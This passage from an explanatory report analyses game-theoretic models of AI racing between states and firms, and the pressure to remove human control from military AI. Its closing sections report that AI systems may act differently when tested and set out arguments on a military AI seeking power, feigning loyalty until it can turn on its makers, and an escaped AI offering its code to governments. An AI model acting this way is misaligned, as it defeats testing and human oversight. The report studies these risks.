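- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This requires a gap between them. If Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both did the same, so it has little to gain by racing. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the frontrunner pauses. Subversion then occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

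Roussel and colleagues graph the boundaries between these worlds. The figures above and in the next table were calculated for this report from the final formulas in their appendix. The table covers two states that are level with each other.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
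| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |

Between the two limits, the states are in a trust game. It helps a great deal when luck matters more, as it mostly does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. When luck matters little, as in the bottom row, a state would pause against a racing rival only if it thought disaster would be extraordinarily bad.

Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 helps in the same way as making disaster worse. Both increase the drop from defeat to disaster relative to the drop from victory to defeat. If the ratio of the first drop to the second is below 1.6, both states race, and if it is above 8.9, both pause. The government in the last section that thinks disaster ten times as bad as a rival's success has a ratio of 9, so it would pause even if it knew its rival was racing. A government that considers defeat as bad as disaster has a ratio of 0 and would always race.

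These thresholds are less precise than they look. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of those researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but the survey questions were about AI in general, not about how much danger a race would add. The 15 per cent figure also determines both how much speed a state gains by racing and how much risk it takes in the model. If it were 5 per cent, the limits in the table's top row would be 2.9 and 5.2.

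The model's pause also differs from the moratorium in the paper's title. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and takes the winner's advantage, but without any danger, so the pause is a perfectly safe race. A real pause would probably leave some risk, so racing would add less danger than it does in the model. A lasting ban, however, might be more attractive than the model's pause because neither state would have to fear defeat.

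Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since then. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. Their evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the American public, but we can infer much less from it about how leaders in Washington or Beijing would rank disaster against defeat.

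### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the pro-racing view they criticise: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other state is racing or will race.

They add three supporting arguments. AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so every year of delay means going without those benefits. Research on keeping AI under control may depend on having advanced systems, both to study and to do some of the work, so slowing AI down might slow safety research too. And if AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

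A government can rationally choose to race without believing that racing is safe. Suppose it expects its rival to race and thinks that defeat would mean permanent subjugation, which it considers nearly as bad as extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' example, pausing would lower the risk of disaster by only about three percentage points and make defeat much more likely, so the government would race.

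A government might also believe that its own developers are more careful than its rival's. Suppose its AI would cause a disaster one time in ten and its rival's three times in ten. If racing raised its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall risk would fall from 20 to 14 per cent. This argument fails if racing makes its own developers careless enough to cancel that reduction, and each government can make the same argument about the other.

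### Is the prize smaller than racers suppose?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin their reply with the dangers. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- A small group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from building AGI.
- A series of disruptions causes society to collapse.
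- People gradually hand over control to machines because competition pushes them to.

Technical research on AI's goals would directly address only the first of these. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. Racing may also slow the technical work. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. These points seriously weaken the claim that racing helps safety research, although they don't show how likely any of the five catastrophes is.

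Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage. AI may improve in small steps, and being one step ahead of a rival would not be decisive. A state might need to be many steps ahead, and that lead would be hard to keep because rivals could steal the leading system, train their own AI on its answers, or sabotage the project. A self-improving AI might pull far ahead, but rapid improvement also makes loss of control more likely, and a government that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from the lead. James Fearon similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a rival that still had nuclear weapons.

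Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. At first, each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. To account for the dangers, they lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the prize is smaller than racers suppose. Racing alone is now worth no more than shared restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

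This is technically true, but a state still has very little reason to hold back. If its rival holds back, the state gets 3 whatever it does. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but this result depends only on their order.

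Their own arguments support larger changes to the payoffs. If a lead in AI is not decisive, falling behind is less bad, yet they leave the payoff for holding back while the rival races at 0. If it were 2, holding back would never be the worse choice. They also argue that cooperation would bring other benefits, such as joint work on safety. If these raised the value of shared restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be the better choice whenever a state thought its rival more than 50% likely to do the same.

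Supporters of racing can still reply that the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain of this, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. One state's decision to race may convince the other that it must race too, and a state that holds back can use diplomacy or deterrence to influence its rival. This is a reasonable point about real governments, which watch each other for years, but it can't be represented in a payoff table where both sides choose once, without seeing the other's choice.

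### Payoffs that nobody has measured

The competing answers use much the same mathematics. They differ in the numbers they start from, and so in how confident a state must be of its rival's restraint before it should hold back:

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
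| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after both changes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Complete certainty, and then only a tie |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Nobody has measured any of these payoffs. Surveys record what researchers think about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the models need to know how much of that risk comes from racing. Estimates of China's lag in months do not reveal how likely it is to catch up by cutting corners. No government has published how it compares defeat with disaster, and if one did, its rival would have good reason to doubt it. The critics of the prisoner's dilemma have shown that a rational state need not race, but they have not shown that the United States and China are in a trust game. (The critics are also a fairly small group: Dung is one of the authors of Roussel and colleagues' preprint too.)

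The models above also assume that both states see the danger the same way, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may disagree about it. Suppose two evenly matched states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in Roussel and colleagues' model, and Blue rates the harm from lost control at 5 while Red rates it at 1. Blue would prefer to pause if Red did. But Red races whatever Blue does, and once Blue knows this, its best choice is to race too. A race between two states can therefore have the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma even if only one of them sees it as a prisoner's dilemma.

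## Does the risk of a shared disaster slow a race that lasts for years?

Economists have also modelled races that last for years, in which each side can watch the other and speed up or pause at any time. In one model, a high enough risk of disaster leads rivals to pause at least some of the time, but in another, the size of the disaster has no effect on when they deploy a dangerous system.

### Slowing down together

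The first of these models comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety research advances on its own at a constant speed g, which is less than one. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival does.

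The alternative to racing is pacing, in which both firms advance exactly as fast as safety does. What happens depends on whether the yearly rate of disaster is above or below two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Suppose that α is 50 per cent a year, β is 45 per cent and g is one half, and that the danger is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. The cutoffs are then 2.5 and 25 per cent a year:

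- Below 2.5 per cent, pacing can't last. Racing together makes profits grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, and this outweighs the danger.
- Between 2.5 and 25 per cent, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. Both would be better off pacing, but each does better to race if it expects its rival to race regardless.
- Above 25 per cent, the firms can't settle into racing all the time. Racing instead of pacing adds 25 points to a firm's own growth, and the danger now outweighs even that. A firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

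The middle range is a trust game spread over many years. Slowing down can make sense for a firm because its rival will respond. The leader slows or pauses, the other firm races until it has caught up, and from then on both keep to a slower pace. If either breaks away, the punishment can be that both race permanently. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down when its rival never will ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make racing the better choice.

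Even firms that would both rather pace may be unable to. They may have started too late, since a pause does nothing about the danger from systems that are already ahead of safety. If safety needs too long to catch up, two level firms do better to keep racing. Secrecy is the other obstacle. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With the same figures and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the limits are:

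| Rate of disaster per year | Longest wait for safety that firms will accept | Longest time a firm can hide its progress without ruining pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 years | 10 months |
| 10% | 8.0 years | 3.8 years |
| 20% | 9.0 years | 12 years |

So a greater danger makes pacing more stable as well as more desirable. The last column is based on the assumption that systems become dangerous only when released, so it leaves out accidents during secret development.

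### Who stops first?

The same two economists published another model in July, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which their September paper cites as separate work. In this model, firms can't restart once they have stopped. The danger comes only from pushing the technology forward, so it ends when both firms stop.

If each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race ends once the danger is so great that a firm with no active rival would rather stop than continue. If one of two active firms stops at that point, the other sees this and stops too. Each firm knows this, so neither has to fear stopping first.

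This reasoning fails when a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. Each firm therefore wants the other to stop first, and the result is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer until one gives way. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if the average delay in noticing exceeds (λ − α + β)/(rα), where λ is the rate of disaster and r is the discount rate.

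Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a disaster rate of λ = 1, a discount rate of r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, the longest safe delay is 15 years. The limit is this long because λ = 1 means a 63 per cent chance of disaster every year, which gives firms a strong reason to stop. It falls to six years if λ is 0.55, or if λ stays at 1 and the discount rate rises to 0.25, as it might for leaders who think mainly about their own term of office. When detection is fast, the firms still go somewhat too far, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

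Suppose next that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that will never stop. With the original numbers and an average delay of two years, the result depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 per cent, they race until disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may both stop at once or both race until disaster.
- Above 17 per cent, two willing firms become much less likely to race for ever as trust grows.

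Better monitoring can make it harder for the firms to stop together. At a trust level of about 8 per cent, they can do so if it takes more than 2.3 years on average for one to see that the other has stopped. If the average delay is between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each is tempted to keep racing until it has seen the other stop. Below seven months, they can again, because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response. Trust levels this low are enough only because the threat in the example is so severe, and a milder threat would require more trust.

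### Why a worse disaster might deter nobody

David Tan, a finance scholar, reaches a much bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025 with the subtitle "The Suicide Region and the Race to Artificial General Intelligence". Two states are each able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. It succeeds with probability π and brings the state that goes first a prize V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

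- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys.
- −(1 − π)D for the state that waits while its rival deploys.

Both expressions contain (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying is better than waiting whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. A state that doesn't strike keeps the peace, which is worth 0, so it should strike only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 10 and π = 0.8, the thresholds are:

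| Cost of disaster (D) | Smallest prize worth deploying AGI for | Smallest prize worth a nuclear first strike for |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 |

The nuclear threshold rises further if the strike is likely to fail. With a 10 per cent chance of success and D = 1,000, the prize would have to be worth 9,100.

If the prize is 100 and the loss from a disaster, D, is 1,000, a state that deploys AGI can expect −130, and one that waits while its rival deploys can expect −200. Both would get 0 if neither deployed. Each state therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and it widens as D grows.

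A larger disaster can speed up the race if each state believes its own system is safer. Suppose a state thinks its AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. With D = 1,000, deploying before its rival cuts its expected loss from 300 to 200, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

### Would the rival go ahead anyway?

When the loser gets nothing, the nuclear formula also gives the conditions under which deploying AGI is better than nobody deploying it. The table's two columns differ only in what happens to a state that waits. Waiting avoids the disaster in a nuclear standoff, but in Tan's AGI race the rival deploys at once and the risk is just as high.

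A state might be unsure which of these it faces. Let q be the probability that the rival goes ahead if the state holds back. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − π)D, and deploying is better only if V is above (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π. This gives Tan's threshold at q = 1 and the nuclear one at q = 0. With D = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 12.5 if the rival is certain to go ahead, 37.5 if it is 90 per cent likely to, and 137.5 if it is 50 per cent likely to. The size of the disaster has no effect on the threshold only if the state is certain that the rival will go ahead. If the state has any doubt, the risk of a large enough disaster will deter it from deploying first, provided it thinks the two systems are equally safe.

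The same is true of Abraham and colleagues' trust game, where the size of the danger matters to a country unless it is certain its rival will accelerate. Tan explains the contrast by saying that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. But the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers are also in the middle of a race, and one can still stop because the other will see it and respond. In effect, q is lower when rivals can observe and respond to each other. A credible threat to sabotage the rival's project might lower it too.

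The danger also affects a state's choice between racing and pausing if the state's own haste adds to it. This is why, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state pauses whatever its rival does if the disaster would be bad enough.

Tan's thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. In his model, safety improves with time, but he leaves the best time to deploy, and the value of waiting a little longer, to later research. The model is therefore better evidence about the last days of a race than about the years before.

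Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would not slow the race, because it would only raise each state's estimate of D. This follows if q stays at 1. But a warning shot might also make each state more confident that the other would stop, which would change the threshold a good deal.

### How much of the race is about winning?

The economist Li Gan, whose model of AI laboratories appeared earlier in the discussion of the number of competitors, tries to quantify the reasons laboratories move so fast. Gan considers the period between AI that can automate programming for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them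 all.

Gan asks how much risk a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. (The measure is cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when risks are small.) If one rule bound all three, the answer would be 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the monthly discount rate. For a racing laboratory it is 8.3 points, made up of three parts:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25 points.
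- Each laboratory counts only its own third of the damage its speed may do, which adds 0.5 points.
- The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5 points. This part equals κ(N − 1)w, where N is the number of laboratories, w = 0.5 is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, and κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

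Removing these motives would have very large effects in the model:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the damage its speed may do | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule binds all of them | 0.06% | 6% |

If the contest is removed first, the risk falls by 63 of the 69 points (91 per cent) that separate the top and bottom rows, so the contest seems to explain nearly all of the gap. If the laboratories are first made to count all the damage, the contest explains only 39 per cent of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the damage gives three times as much weight, relative to the damage, to everything it gains from speed, including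 better odds of winning.

The contest's large role partly results from how the model is set up. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, then sets κ at whatever value makes them do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and ignored damage can't explain. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, impatience and ignored damage more than explain the assumed speed. A laboratory may thus race because it thinks the danger is small rather than because it is desperate to win. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of 5 to 10 per cent, although the surveys didn't ask about development at full speed.

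One laboratory can do little alone. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is still 57 per cent. Making every laboratory spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent lowers the risk to 54 per cent, but they also race harder. (Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, not to slow the race.)

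### From firms to states

Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but neither develops the application. Gan leaves the analysis of countries to a companion paper. Only Tan writes about countries from the start.

Some differences between states and firms favour restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models and in Gan's, a firm that suffers a disaster loses only its future profits. A government would presumably also care about its citizens' lives, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* confirms that firms that counted such losses could pace more easily. There are also only two leading states, and each would bear a large share of the harm from any disaster it caused.

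If one state's gain in power is almost exactly the other's loss, β is nearly equal to α, and the lower cutoff in the first model falls almost to zero. Even a small danger then makes pacing possible, because the two states gain almost nothing if both race. But the upper cutoff doesn't move, so racing remains possible too. Each state's expectations of the other therefore matter over a wider range of danger levels.

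A decisive strategic advantage would weaken these results more. In the first model, a firm that falls behind earns less but can still catch up or retaliate by racing. A state that had been overpowered could do neither, so the threat that sustains pacing would disappear just when its rival was about to win. Gan's formula also implies that pacing is harder to sustain when a lead is more decisive. For two states that cared only about the prize, with his values for impatience and the benefit of a head start, a month's delay would have to remove 8 points of risk to sustain pacing, about the same as for three laboratories. If each month's lead doubled a state's odds of winning, the delay would have to remove about 70 points, far more than any month of delay does in his calibration.

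Secrecy is also a bigger problem between states, because a state can use a military system for years without showing it to anyone, while a company has to release its systems to earn money from them. With the figures used earlier, hiding progress for a year would ruin pacing at a disaster rate of 4 per cent, but not at 10 per cent.

Sharing the prize is hard to enforce between states, and the loser's share would also have to be very large. In Tan's model, with I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000, states would wait as long as their joint interest requires only if the loser received about 49 per cent of the prize.

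Pacing in the first model also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. A firm can accept this if it expects safe profits afterwards. Washington would have to slow down until China caught up, and then trust China not to overtake it.

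## Would armed forces keep advanced AI under human control?

Armed forces are already deciding how much of a battle to hand over to machines, long before anyone has built a superintelligence. The models above treat loss of control as one risk of disaster, which grows when developers hurry. In a military setting, control can fail in three different ways:

- Operators can't direct the system, because it malfunctions, meets conditions its designers did not foresee, or gives them false information.
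- Commanders delegate more than they meant to. The system works, but human approval becomes a formality.
- The system pursues goals of its own and resists attempts to stop it.

### Why commanders want weapons that obey

Armed forces have a stronger interest than most buyers of AI in systems that obey orders, because officers are responsible for what their units do and governments want to decide when fighting starts and stops. Armed forces are also used to testing and certifying dangerous machinery.

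The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Gallego (2026), a US senator, describes the current version as requiring that such weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow people to shut them down. Senior officials must also approve them. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons could already act fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. So the US military is holding back autonomy it already has, but a new policy could remove that restraint without any new technology.

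China has also declared limits. In papers for United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn on their own. Few weapons that armed forces would want have all five features. For example, a drone that hunts people on its own but can be switched off would arguably fall outside the description.

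In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is the clearest sign that the two rivals see a common interest in human control, but it included no way to check compliance.

### Why rivalry works against control

The strongest pressure to delegate comes from speed. If one side's machines can find and hit a target in seconds, an opponent who waits for an officer to approve each shot may lose the exchange. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, a human currently starts each action, but the new text describes future systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors it. Pentagon planners also wrote that the speed of war and rivals'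 progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true, since the official described current practice and the planners described the future. The doctrine is still important evidence because it cites a rival's progress as a reason to remove human approval, and Chinese planners could reason the same way about the United States.

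Rivalry can also shorten testing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the president's memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego worries that a hurried revision will compress testing and leave operators less room for judgement. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, had warned in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the belief in a race was more dangerous than falling behind in AI, because it would lead every country to deploy unsafe systems.

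Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) that even a long test may not resemble a war. Makers of self-driving cars can test them on real roads, but an army can't rehearse what its enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to surprise it. Some tactics will appear for the first time in battle, and nobody can predict how a machine will respond to them.

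Danzig also doubts that a human in the loop provides much protection. Most officers now see a battle through screens, so the person who approves a strike depends on data that computers have sorted and interpreted. If an AI blamed Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, a human would still decide whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, reports that its advisers similarly fear that human control over nuclear decisions may be necessary but insufficient.

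American Patriot missile batteries failed in this way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One battery's computer mistook a British jet for an enemy, and both crewmen died after the operators failed to override it in time. The army then ordered the batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, delegating control that nobody had meant to delegate, and its battery killed a US Navy pilot. Both accidents happened without advanced AI or a machine with its own goals.

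In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig predicts that the American national security establishment will "lose control of what it creates" several times. He uses the phrase broadly, to cover accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions between complex systems, not only machines that resist being shut down. Deterrence does not protect against most of these because it cannot discourage mistakes. New weapons also spread to countries with lower safety standards, so Danzig expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk.

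### A delegation game

Suppose Blue and Red each choose between keeping human approval for every use of force and automating it. In this illustration, both get 3 if they keep approval. If only one automates, it gets 4 because it can act faster, and the other gets 1. If both automate, neither is faster and each gets 2. Each side that automates also reduces both sides' payoffs by an expected accident loss, k, because a machine's mistake can start a war that neither wanted.

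| Delegation game | Red keeps approval | Red automates |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1 − k, 4 − k |
| Blue automates | 4 − k, 1 − k | 2 − 2k, 2 − 2k |

If Red keeps approval, automating changes Blue's payoff from 3 to 4 − k. If Red automates, automating changes Blue's payoff from 1 − k to 2 − 2k. In both cases Blue gains 1 and loses k. So whatever Red does, automating is better for Blue if k is below 1, and keeping approval is better if k is above 1.

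When k is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states automate, although each would get 3 if neither did. They get 2 each when k is 0, 1 when k is 0.5 and 0.2 when k is 0.9. Just above 1, they both keep approval and get 3 again. The worst outcome therefore comes from machines that are almost dangerous enough to deter commanders from automating.

An agreement to keep humans in charge changes nothing in this version of the game, because each state would break it if k is below 1 and neither needs it if k is above 1. The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision where a mistake would do the most harm, so k there is probably far above 1 for both countries. We can infer little from it about air defence, drones or cyber operations, where a single mistake does less harm and speed matters more.

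Agreements can matter if a slow force facing a fast one risks total defeat. Suppose that keeping human approval alone is worth −2 − k instead of 1 − k. A state whose rival automates should then automate too unless k is above 4. If its rival keeps approval, the threshold is still 1. Between 1 and 4, the states are in a trust game. At k = 2, a state should keep approval only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. A weaker nuclear power may see its position this way if a rival might disarm it in minutes. Partly for this reason, Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would hold to its assurances.

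Automated forces may also be more dangerous together than their separate risks suggest. Scharre compares them in Foreign Policy (2018) to trading programs that can make a stock market plunge within minutes. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have none, so a similar spiral could become what he calls a flash war. If k is 0.5 in the original game and each side loses a further 1 when both automate, each gets 0 when both automate but would get 0.5 by keeping approval while the other automated. The game is then chicken, in which one state automates and the other keeps approval to avoid a flash war, even though that leaves it at a disadvantage.

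All these versions assume that two automated forces are worse for both sides than two forces under human approval. Some defenders of autonomous weapons reject this because they expect machines to aim more precisely than soldiers. If precision raised the payoff for mutual automation from 2 to 3.5, before accounting for accidents, the two states would be better off if both automated, as long as k was below 0.25.

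### Who estimates the risk of accidents?

States have to estimate k, and Danzig holds that the military cannot reliably estimate such risks. A state can therefore misjudge whether k is above or below the threshold and act on that mistake. There are several reasons to expect its estimate to be too low.

The people who know most about a weapon are often the contractor selling it and the programme office that has promised to deliver it. Testers may be more independent, but they can report only the failures they have seen. Secrecy limits what one service learns from another's accidents, and years without disaster make people complacent. Rendall and colleagues think people have already become complacent about nuclear weapons. Neither side has much reason to count harm to neutral countries, so that may also be left out.

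Shorter testing makes the problem worse. Suppose an accident would lose the state 100 points, and an automated system causes an accident in 2 per cent of crises. Then k is 2, and the state should keep human approval. The state runs simulated crises and deploys the system if it sees no accident.

| Simulated crises | Chance that the system passes | Chance that at least one of two states' systems passes |
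|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 25% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In the last column, each state tests its own system, and the two systems are equally dangerous. This case illustrates what Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party determines the result for everyone. If only Blue's system passes, Blue automates and gets 2, while Red keeps human approval and gets −1. Both would have got 3 if Blue had known that its system was dangerous.

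The table also overstates how much the tests show, because it assumes that a simulated crisis is just like a real one. Danzig's point about surprise is one reason to doubt this. Another, from Rendall and colleagues, is that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when people are testing them, and some then change their behaviour. Even a thousand trials without a failure would show very little about how such a system would act in a real crisis.

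Some biases raise the estimate of risk. A testing office may earn its reputation by finding faults, and a recent accident can frighten a government more than the figures justify. But these biases are probably weaker in a race, because a cautious official can also be blamed if the rival gets advanced AI first.

Danzig's proposed remedy is to work with opponents on shared controls, accident reporting and joint plans for emergencies. The game supports this when k is above 1. Red loses 4 points if Blue wrongly concludes that automation is safe, so Red has good reason to tell Blue about its own accidents. But Blue might suspect a trick to slow it down, and Red would reveal its weapons' weaknesses.

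### Whose limits apply?

For much of 2026, people in Washington argued over who should decide how much the military delegates to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February by ordering officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that he quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. Human Rights Watch campaigns against such weapons, so this is one side's account. The report also says that a January memo on military AI apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

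The dispute shows that one supplier can do little alone. Anthropic faced the same problem as a state that keeps requiring human approval while its rival automates, except that Anthropic's rivals were other American companies. The Pentagon would find it harder to avoid a limit that every supplier accepted, but any one supplier would then gain by relaxing it.

Congress could set a limit that binds them all. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. The senators emphasised human judgement and ultimate responsibility, but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. Those reports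 would give people outside the weapons programmes some evidence for estimating k.

The bill doesn't define human judgement, however. The Arms Control Association criticised the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 for likewise not defining an appropriate level of judgement. A vague standard has some advantages, because a missile interceptor and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision. But it also makes it easy for armed forces to delegate decisions to machines without intending to. An officer who studies each target for an hour before approving it and one who clicks through fifty an hour can both claim to have exercised judgement, so the first practice can turn into the second without anyone announcing a change of policy.

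### Could a military system seek power for itself?

The remaining failure, in which a system pursues its own goals, has the least direct evidence. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that military power would be useful to an advanced AI for almost any goal. In their view, an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no end date, will come into conflict with others whose goals differ, including its makers, governments, and teams building rival AIs. It must be able to defeat them to achieve its goals, so it will try to acquire the means. Turchin and Denkenberger define those means broadly, as anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation. They think that even an AI meant to benefit everyone would need them to protect people from other AIs.

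The argument is weaker for an AI with limited aims. A system that defends one ship for one week does not need to control the world. Turchin and Denkenberger list AIs that never adopt new subgoals as one possible solution, but warn that a rival could gain an advantage by ignoring this restriction. How far the argument applies to armed forces therefore depends on what they tell their AI to do. An order to intercept missiles is less worrying than an order to keep the country ahead of all its enemies indefinitely, but a state racing for superintelligence would want something closer to the latter.

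They also explain why such an AI might come from a military project. An AI that rebels early has to improve itself while escaping its makers, who become its first enemies. One that cooperates gets their money, computers and protection. Projects in which humans and AI work together to gain power should therefore move fastest, and armed forces are well placed to run them. The AI could still turn on its makers after they had won.

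If this is right, years of obedient service would not prove that a system was safe, because a loyal AI and a patient disloyal one would behave the same way. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on military testing, but it also weakens the argument, since good behaviour can never count against it. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as direct examination of a system's goals or cases in which AI systems broke rules when they had something to gain.

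Rivalry might also help a system that had already escaped human control. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A country losing the race might accept the offer.

### The incidents of 2026

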